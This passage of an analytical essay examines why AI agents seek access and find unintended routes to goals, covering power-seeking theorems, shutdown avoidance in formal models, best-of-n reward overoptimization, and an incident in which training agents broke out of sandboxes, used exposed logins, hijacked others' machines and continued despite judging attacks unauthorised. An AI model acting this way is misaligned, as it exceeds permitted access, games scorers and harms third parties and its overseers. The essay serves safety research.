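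Sharadin applies the same test to Bostrom's argument. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources is more useful than acquiring none, but an agent rarely has to choose between just those two. Extreme resources are more useful than moderate ones only for goals that require them, and many goals don't. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million. Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income for AI agents would make it rare for them to face a choice between extreme resources and none.

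A defender of Bostrom could reply that some goals have no upper limit, since there is always another digit of pi to calculate, and that an agent can rarely be certain it has achieved even a limited goal, so it could always use more resources to check its work. These replies are reasonable, but a defender who makes them accepts much of Sharadin's point. Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without assumptions about the agent's goals, and these replies work only for agents that have unlimited goals or will use many resources for a tiny increase in certainty.

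Sharadin's objection depends on some moderate amount of resources being enough. No amount is enough if a task can't be completed by the intended route. Each new login or server leaves the agent about as far from success as before, so it still has a reason to try something else that might help. An agent with a narrow, limited goal can therefore keep acquiring access for as long as its budget lasts, and from the outside this may look just like a search for power in general.

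### Changes that a goal does not count

The agents that overloaded OpenAI's package server in July had sought control of it as a means to their goal. The outage was a side effect that helped none of them, so it needs a different explanation from their attempt to gain control.

A goal usually refers to only a few features of the world. The invoice agent's goal refers to forty tests, so two plans that pass the same tests are equally good by that standard, even if one of them also deletes a colleague's files. If the plan that leaves the files alone has a 90 per cent chance of success and the destructive one has a 90.1 per cent chance, a planner that considers only the tests will choose the destructive one, because deleting the files does not lower that plan's score.

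Developers can try to prevent this by specifying the goal more completely, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that rewards, like contracts, routinely leave things out, mainly because covering everything is impossible or too expensive. People who sign an incomplete contract can expect a third party to fill the gaps later, when more is known, but an agent in a sandbox often has nobody to ask. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, giving GPT-5 a way to ask for human help made it cheat much less often.

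Leaving things people value out of an agent's goal does more damage when those things and the goal depend on the same limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person and an agent in a world with limited resources, where the agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes that the person values. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

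Suppose, for example, that a company's server has 100 units of computing time to divide between an agent's task, which gets *a* units, and everyone else's work, which gets *b*. The agent's reward is *a*. The company cares about both, and its utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each unit lost from either share matters more to the company when fewer remain.

| Units for the agent's task (its reward) | Units for everyone else | Company's utility |
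|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |

At first, giving more time to the agent's task also benefits the company. Past an even split of time, giving the task more still raises the agent's reward but lowers the company's utility, which can fall without limit. Most of that loss comes at the end, when the agent's reward is rising by only fractions of a unit.

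The result depends on how the company's utility is defined and on the agent being able to take time from others. If the utility were *a* + *b*, it would be 100 however the time was divided, and the agent's incomplete reward would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the reward refer to the full state of the world, or letting the person update it over time, can lead to better outcomes.

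An agent that does not seek power may still do serious damage because a plan with side effects was slightly better by the only standard it used to compare plans.

### Counting possible goals

Omohundro and Bostrom made their argument in words, and later researchers tried to express it mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which actions are best for most of the goals an agent might have. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each one and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

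Their definition of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they imagine that the agent's reward function R, which gives each state its reward, comes from some probability distribution D. The power of a state s is then:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value, the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards if its reward function were R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. E is the average over all the reward functions in D, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore roughly how well the agent could do from s, averaged across many possible goals.

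Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to one end state, and the right path leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any one of three others. Once the agent reaches an end state, it stays there forever. Its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way don't matter. The rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability.

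Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the POWER of the left end state is 1/2, the average of a single draw. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the junction approaches 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The probability of going right is also 3/4, but this match is a coincidence of the even spread, since other distributions would change the POWER but not the probability.

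If γ is 0, the agent compares only the next state on each side, so it is equally likely to go either way. The three further options on the right affect its choice only if it looks beyond its next step.

The main theorems don't require rewards to be drawn independently. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain kinds of symmetry, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. For example, if the four rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 1 in an unknown order, 18 of the 24 ways to assign them to the end states put the 10 on the right.

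Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which such models often represent as a single end state that the agent can't leave. In one Pac-Man position, going left means immediate death, while other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score. They conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

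The theorem does not always predict harm. Turner and colleagues note that an optimal policy would tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it leaves fewer options. But an agent whose reward does not depend on the vase has no such reason to avoid breaking it, so this part of the theory does not protect against side effects.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal, either. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of 1/3 and the second with a probability of 2/3, so the action that leads to less POWER is better for most goals.

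*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the theorem to systems that need not be optimal, as long as changing some parameter can redirect them. This matters because trained models are rarely optimal. The result can apply even to a rule that does no planning, such as one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other redirects the rule from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. If B is a larger set of outcomes than A, most settings lead to the larger set. The result doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses A, because changing the number can't redirect it.

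This theorem does not require the agent to be optimal, but it still relies on counting parameter settings. It holds for most of them, and the setting that developers choose may be an exception.

### What the counting leaves open

The count depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. In the fork example, suppose the left path leads to nine versions of the same end state, which differ only in the number on an internal counter. If all twelve end states receive independent rewards, going left is now optimal with a probability of 9/12.

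Nobody would expect this to change how a real agent behaves. But if the theorem were a reliable guide, developers could make shutdown attractive just by adding versions of it. One could sensibly reply that an agent would value the nine versions alike because they are so similar, but Thorstad points out that this reply gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. We can't tell whether a real agent has more reasons to go right without knowing which differences matter to it.

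Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that goals are random, but still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait for the next. If Sia's desires are random, she is more likely to wait on the first day than to take the prize, because she would take it only if she preferred it to all the later ones. With four prizes, this is the same as the fork example.

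But having more choices is different from surviving or having more resources. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible futures, so a random Sia is biased towards playing, even though it could kill her.

Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, a bias towards keeping current desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

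Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the original idea. He treats a position as the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that the agent could bring about from it. A position gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. He then asks what an agent with random preferences would choose, without assuming a particular distribution of preferences.

| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it over the other |
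|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | Almost certainly |
| The other's options with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least half the time |
| The other's options with the outcomes relabelled, with room to improve in every direction | More than half the time |

These results support a preference for information that an agent can get without giving anything up. The agent can still carry out any plan it had before, so learning this way never reduces what it can do. Neither does gaining all-purpose resources such as money or computing capacity, although Tarsney regards this as more of an idealization.

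Getting real information often has a downside. The July agents avoided seeing their own flags because they believed that seeing them could make them fail a check. No such check existed, but avoiding the flags was sensible given that belief.

Most real choices also close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can always rank such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first position, where it is certain to get a good result, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2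 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behavior best when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Convergence may predict very little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent values.

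### From random goals to trained models

Developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, even though we should expect an arbitrary one to favor power-seeking under their conditions. Tarsney likewise does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the designers in the example of the fork want the agent to go left and stop. Training gives it a goal that favors this 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent of cases, training fails completely and the goal is random. The chance that going right is optimal is then:

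0.10 × 3/4 = 7.5 per cent

The 3/4 comes from the theorem, but the answer depends mostly on how often training fails, which can't be derived from the theorem. Training failures also aren't random. A model that learned to persist because it was rewarded for persisting has a particular tendency, and counting all possible goals is a poor way to find out which one.

Thorstad illustrates the point with a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of the person's values would favor some crime. But the person isn't kind by luck, because their values came from upbringing and moral learning rather than random rearrangement. He expects something similar of capable models. He reports that GPT-4o, when asked to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider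 infecting people with tumors to speed up the research.

His general point about rearranged values is sound, but the GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence about agents. A model that gives the right answer to a question about a hypothetical plan may still act differently after millions of tokens of failed attempts.

Even if an agent would seek some power, it takes a further argument to show that it would seek dangerous amounts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, since a state may place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad adds that an agent could have power, as Turner and colleagues define it, and use it to benefit humanity. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense, although it often will if they want different things and neither gives way.

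These objections weaken predictions about agents whose goals are unknown. They do much less to weaken the explanation of the invoice agent, or of agents that seek access to a server because their task seems to require it. In those cases we know the goal and what the agent lacks, so we don't need to count possible goals. Gallow's question about costs still applies, but developers can investigate it by changing the budget, the instructions or the task.

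So far, the public evidence mostly fits the narrower explanation. In the network bypasses that Anthropic found in training, Claude Mythos Preview used its access only for the task. The agent that had been assigning work in July appeared to stop pursuing Hugging Face once Hugging Face seemed unconnected to ExploitGym.

Other agents kept collecting credentials, and nearly half of those whose motives METR examined were partly exploring opportunistically. This could reflect a more general tendency to acquire access. But these agents still believed they had no way past the scorer's check, so their task was unfinished and any new credential might have helped. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer would have to let such an agent complete its task and recognize that it had done so, leave it with plenty of tokens, and see whether it stopped collecting credentials.

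## Why does a longer search find more unintended ways to reach a goal?

An agent facing a hard task tries one plan after another until one appears to pass. The longer it searches, the more plans it tries, and some of them will be plans that nobody intended. A short calculation can separate the effect of a long search from that of an impossible task.

### Two routes to a pass

Let p be the chance that an attempt passes by the intended route, and q the chance that it passes by an unintended one. Suppose that both chances stay the same from one attempt to the next and that the agent stops at its first pass. The chance that this first pass is unintended is q / (p + q). The chance that an agent has passed by an unintended route within N attempts is:

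q / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The part in square brackets is the formula for repeated attempts, with p + q as the chance of success. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same expression for a system that generates many answers and submits one that an imperfect checker has accepted. The correct answers that the checker accepts correspond to intended passes, and the wrong ones it accepts to unintended passes.

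Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the goal as intended and a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching it in an unintended way. If the agent stops at its first success, the search takes 48 attempts on average, and about 5 per cent of successes are unintended. If the agent has no chance of reaching the goal as intended, it keeps searching until it finds an unintended way or its budget runs out. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding one.

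The last column of this table covers a hypothetical benchmark in which 35 per cent of the tasks are impossible, the middle of the range that ExploitGym's developers estimated.

| Attempts allowed per task | Chance of an unintended pass on a solvable task | Chance of an unintended pass on an impossible task | Unintended share of all passes on the mixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 7% |
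| 100 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 63% | 29% |

On a single task, p and q determine the share of passes that are unintended, which is 100 per cent when the task is impossible. A longer search only makes the agent more likely to pass at all. The risk keeps growing with more attempts on the impossible task, but on the solvable task it levels off below 5 per cent, so a million attempts would be hardly more dangerous than a few hundred.

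On the mixed benchmark, a longer search also raises the share of passes that are unintended, although no agent's behavior changes. Agents pass most of the solvable tasks early, so a larger share of the later passes comes from impossible tasks. The chance that a pass is unintended rises from 7 per cent on the first attempt to about 20 per cent after 100 failures, so evaluators with limited time should check the late passes first.

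Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real data in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of hidden tests. The more attempts they allowed, the more often the accepted program was wrong, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and only the hard ones were left. The increase was steep for some models and gradual for others, and they could not explain the difference. When they treated the harm from a wrong program as four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free.

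The incorrect programs examined in the experiment had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers, an error the ordinary tests didn't check for. The experiment involved no attempt to cheat, so a long search can find gaps in a test by accident.

### What the calculation leaves out

Over a real agent's successive attempts, p falls as the agent runs out of permitted ideas, and q may rise as it learns about its surroundings. Both changes would make unintended passes more common late in a run than the table shows.

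The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every solvable task. As METR's results for GPT-5 showed, an average can hide tasks on which p is close to zero. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solves 44 of 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. A search is almost as likely to fail on a solvable task with a tiny p as on an impossible one.

Unintended attempts may also use fewer tokens than honest ones. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, reports that attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. If a shortcut uses a fifth as many tokens as an honest attempt, the same budget allows five times as many shortcuts. Agents attempted an exploit in at least one run on 15 of the 20 tasks that the benchmark's developers audited. Some of these attempts took more than 30 steps, but none earned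 any reward. A well-guarded scorer can therefore keep q close to zero even when agents often try to cheat.

But even when q is low, failed attempts can have side effects, which the calculation leaves out because it counts only passes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never found a general way past the check they imagined, so they would hardly appear in the table. Yet they took over other companies' machines during their failed attempts. A longer search includes more such attempts, whether or not any of them works.

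Finally, q depends on both what the agent can find and whether it is willing to use what it finds. Zhong and colleagues' experiment showed that this willingness can depend heavily on the agent's instructions.

### Choosing the highest score

Many tasks have a numerical score instead of a pass mark, and an agent or its developer keeps the attempt that scores highest. People often cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as a warning about this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This happens because an attempt can score highly by being good or by benefiting from a measurement error, and choosing the highest score selects for both.

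Let the measured score u be the true value v plus an error e. Suppose that v and e are independent, that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and that their variances are σ_v² and σ_e². Then the expected true value of an attempt with a measured score of u is:

E[v | u] = u × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

For example, an agent writes many versions of a program, and a scorer estimates how many minutes each one saves compared with the average version. The true savings and the scorer's errors both have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A version that appears to save 40 minutes saves 40 × 100 / (100 + 100) = 20 minutes on average. If the errors had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, that version would save 8 minutes on average.

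With the smaller errors, the best of ten versions appears to save about 22 minutes but actually saves 11. The best of 1,000 appears to save 46 but actually saves 23. The overestimate and the real saving both roughly double. With errors of this kind, a longer search increases the overestimate without reducing the real saving.

Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose one version in 10,000 has a timing fault that adds between 1,000 and 10,000 minutes to its measured saving. A search of ten versions has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a faulty one. A search of 100,000 will include about ten, and one of them will almost certainly rank first. Its rank depends almost entirely on the size of the timing error, so on average it will be barely better than a version chosen at random, and nearly all the benefit of the shorter search will be lost.

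Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score t rises:

E[v | v + e ≥ t] → E[v]

As the required score rises, the expected true value can approach what it would be with no selection at all. If the errors are light-tailed enough and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

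To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are language models trained to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too. They also acknowledge that errors and true value are probably not independent in practice.

A loophole in an agent's scorer resembles the faulty timer more than normal measurement error. Most attempts get roughly the score they deserve, but a few get a perfect score without earning it.

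### How too much selection lowers quality

Researchers first measured the effect carefully in reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a true score to compare with a reward model's imperfect one, but human judgments were too expensive. They therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In a method called best-of-n, a language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and a smaller reward model picked the one it scored highest.

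The gold score of the chosen answer first rose with n and then fell. It closely followed a simple formula:

R = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions were still accurate when they tested it up to 60,000.

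With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would be 0.83 for the best of ten answers, peak at 1.0 for the best of about 150, and drop to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The small reward model would still score the best of 60,000 highest.

Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because under their formula the true value always rises with the measured one. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection picks answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. The fall was smaller with larger reward models and with those trained on more data.

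They did not study deliberate manipulation of the score because their models weren't capable of it, and they warned that their formulas might break down for models that were. By July 2026 agents were trying to tamper with a scorer, so there is little reason to expect the formulas to predict how such agents behave.

### Newer results on selection at run time

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. They prove that under common conditions, the expected true score either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, a developer can stop increasing n at the peak, which they call the hacking threshold. Finding the peak requires a sample of true scores,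 and a developer who could obtain those easily might not need the imperfect score. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a more resource-intensive judge once, to set the limit on n.

The losses can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose among them. They also tried lowering the scores of unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and counted an answer as unusual if the prediction error was large. Each entry in this table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

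| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On BBH-Hard, accuracy fell to a tenth of its peak when the reward model chose among 512 answers. The penalty helped in every case but didn't eliminate the decline. On the two harder tests, Yu and colleagues got better results by ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. The percentages are weak evidence about leading models because the language model had only about 3 billion parameters, but they show how badly a reward model can fail on questions unlike those it suits.

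Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. In their theoretical model, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the amount of optimization, measured in the same way as d² in Gao and colleagues' formula. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization can't improve the result and may make it worse. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Adding feedback helps only slowly, because doubling the achievable improvement requires raising M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

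*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general argument about an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever plan does best by a fixed, imperfect goal that judges only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Random behavior is safe because extreme outcomes take skill to bring about. An agent of limited ability can be both safe and useful, so the result resembles the curve for best-of-n, with ability in place of n.

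The conclusion depends heavily on the conditions, which describe a world where optimizing an arbitrary goal goes far worse than doing nothing in particular. These conditions are plausible for a superintelligent agent but much less so for one that repairs invoices in a sandbox. Ability is also not the same as a token budget, although a larger budget lets an agent carry out plans it couldn't otherwise finish.

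The best-of-n experiments also differ from July because the reward model scored every answer, so its actual errors affected which one was selected. The July agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer. High scores didn't lead them to its weaknesses, and they passed over the easiest way to exploit them, which was to submit the flags they had calculated. Goodhart's law explains why there was a gap between the score and the intended goal, but not why the agents looked for it where they did.

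### Blocking one route

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI alignment page from the wiki Arbital, argues that when developers block an unintended route, a capable agent will tend to find the most similar plan that the block doesn't cover.

In the page's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. When they penalize forcing drugs on people, it plans to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. Each rule blocks the last plan but doesn't change why the AI chose it. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned behavior probably scored highly by the agent's standard, so similar behavior is likely to score highly too.

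Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The agent must choose plans by their results or use some similar kind of search. There must be too many possible plans for anyone to list all the relevant ones. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a ban on the center square leaves no hidden equivalent. Finally, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. An agent attacking software on a real network meets all three conditions.

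Blocking one unintended route lowers the chance of an unintended pass, but allowing more attempts can cancel the reduction. Suppose several routes together produce the 0.1 per cent chance of an unintended pass on each attempt, and the most likely route accounts for 0.06 percentage points of it. Blocking that route reduces q to 0.04 per cent, so on an impossible task, the chance of an unintended pass in 1,000 attempts falls from 63 to 33 per cent. With 2,500 attempts, it is back at 63 per cent. In this example, the block has the same effect as cutting the number of attempts by 60 per cent, so a developer who blocks the route and then triples the number of attempts ends up with a higher chance of an unintended pass than before.

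The July incident fits the idea. OpenAI closed the routes to the internet that it knew about, and agents soon got back online through a different flaw in the same package server. But the package server was one of the few things they could reach, so the incident isn't strong evidence that they looked for something similar to the blocked route.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximize a crude goal and then add exceptions one by one, because it would so obviously fail. This is a fair criticism of the happiness example, but companies do patch sandboxes and scorers one flaw at a time. Such a patch leaves the agent with the same goal and the same reasons to keep searching.

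### When more thinking leads an agent to stop

A longer search gives an agent more chances to find an unintended route, but also more time to notice that a plan is forbidden or that its task is broken. An agent that stops at that point does no further harm.

Let r be the chance that the agent decides to stop on any given attempt. On an impossible task, the search now ends in either an unintended pass or a decision to stop, so the chance that it ends in an unintended pass is q / (q + r). With q at 0.1 per cent and r at 1 per cent, this is about 9 per cent, however large the budget. If the agent never decided to stop, the chance of an unintended pass would approach 100 per cent as the budget grew.

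There is little evidence that longer thinking raises r. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. On ambiguous problems, however, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate. *EvilGenie* doesn't rule out that capable models still cheat, but only on tasks harder than those in the benchmark. It also compares different models, so it can't show what happens when one model thinks for longer.

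In July, some agents noticed the problem and carried on. OpenAI quotes one that considered the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but returned to its goal of finding a solution. A second reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. PHASEONE10841 recognized an impossible task and asked for help instead of stopping. More thinking had given these agents accurate beliefs, but they had no strong tendency to stop because of them. A research model in Irregular's tests behaved better and stopped after recognizing a real company, although it had already done the damage.

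An agent that can give up will also abandon some tasks it could have solved. If the agent also had a 1 per cent chance of giving up on each attempt at the solvable task, where p is 2 per cent, it would complete the task as intended only 65 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent. Extra thinking is therefore most valuable if it helps the agent tell an impossible task from a hard one, so that it gives up only on the impossible one.

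## Was the cause the goal, the training or the influence of other agents?

One agent that METR quotes recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both the unfinished task and the example of other agents. Training may have mattered too, but a chain of thought is unlikely to show that, because a model normally has no memory of its training attempts.

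Each possible cause predicts something different about how the agents should have behaved.

| Possible main cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from the goal to the means | Agents leave the task when the permitted routes look hopeless, and drop a plan that no longer seems useful |
| Habits rewarded in training | Agents do similar things on unrelated tasks, and later versions of the model do them more often |
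| Influence from other agents | Agents behave differently once they have found the message board |
| Misunderstanding of what was allowed | Agents write that the activity is permitted, and stop when they learn otherwise |

There is little sign of a hidden goal, which some people would add to this list. Fortune (2026) quotes the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw no sign in the incident of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. The detailed reports, which appeared a month after he spoke, mostly support him. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely about escaping people's notice. In one of the exceptions, an agent gave malicious code an innocent-sounding description when submitting it to Hugging Face.

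### What training rewarded

The behavior began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training IM1 and several other research models. These training runs included two of the agents described earlier, one without the documents for a spreadsheet and one without a protein database. On 13 May, the day after the second agent left its note, another agent in the same experiment needed the same database. It had some approved internet access. When its searches failed, it guessed that the exercise had come from Hugging Face and tried to find the file there using a publicly exposed login.

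Other agents discovered the notes that day and began leaving their own. According to OpenAI, the agents didn't need a security flaw to create this first message board, because they wrote to the package server with a login they had been given for installing software. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the server, partly because of information on the board. On the same day, agents with approved access found six exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to set up a relay on the site for their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

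None of these early tasks came from ExploitGym, so that benchmark can't be the complete explanation. The first attempt to break into the package server, on 8 May, also came before there was any message board to encourage it. But in each case an agent lacked something it needed, as we would expect if agents reasoned from the goal to the means. The evidence for a trained habit comes from cases where training rewarded agents for getting around an obstacle.

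OpenAI describes two cases. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and could test its version only by comparing outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied the code into its answer. Beforehand, it had considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." The other agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular update time, but the site's interface had no way to set one. While exploring its environment, the agent found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and it used them to change the time.

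Both agents received a positive reward. The second had arguably followed its instructions, since they required a result that the interface couldn't produce. OpenAI acknowledges that developers sometimes want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide during training which ones to penalize.

### How a few rewards can create a habit

Suppose an agent whose task depends on a missing file can either stop and report the problem or probe its environment for another way to get the file. Stopping earns nothing. Probing works one time in ten and then earns a reward of 1, so its average reward is 0.1. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies the odds of probing rather than stopping by:

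e^(η × (average reward for probing − average reward for stopping))

η sets the size of each adjustment. If η is 0.5, the odds rise by about 5 per cent a round. An agent that at first probes in 1 per cent of its attempts will probe in about 60 per cent after 100 rounds, even though nine out of ten probes fail. If a correct report of a broken task also earned 0.1, the odds would stay the same.

A real model has far more than two options, and it uses the same parameters on every task. Rewarding one successful probe therefore strengthens the tendencies behind it, which may be narrow or broad. The agent with the social media post could have become more likely to check that browser's privileges, or to look for a workaround whenever a tool is missing. Training on many different tasks should strengthen the broad tendency more, because a trick that works in only one environment rarely earns reward.

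After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to review the chains of thought, actions and final answers from past training. OpenAI found that probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to IM1. Cheating had also increased over the runs behind the incident, though most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

A trained habit would produce these increases, but greater capability could also explain them. Models become more capable during training, and a more capable agent may probe more because it is more likely to succeed. In its August summary, OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to IM1's later behavior. All the evidence about training comes from OpenAI, because the question was outside METR's remit.

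In July, Willison suspected that nothing held the agents back because developers add safety training late in development. This could partly explain the behavior of IM1, which was a prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already a public product, so a lack of safety training can't explain everything.

### Learning to aim at the score

Training could also teach a model a more general strategy than probing, which is to work out what its scorer rewards and do that, even when its designers wanted something else. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, points out that this is hard to detect because such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the scorer rewards the right thing.

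Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of it on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. The documents for one copy imply that scorers reward a certain style of code, such as a compact way of writing loops, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reverse the two preferences. The measure is:

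grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

If the first copy writes compact loops 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the 50-point gap means the model tends to side with the scorer. Setting the scorer against another authority matters because a model that had learned only what scorers like might act as if users like it too.

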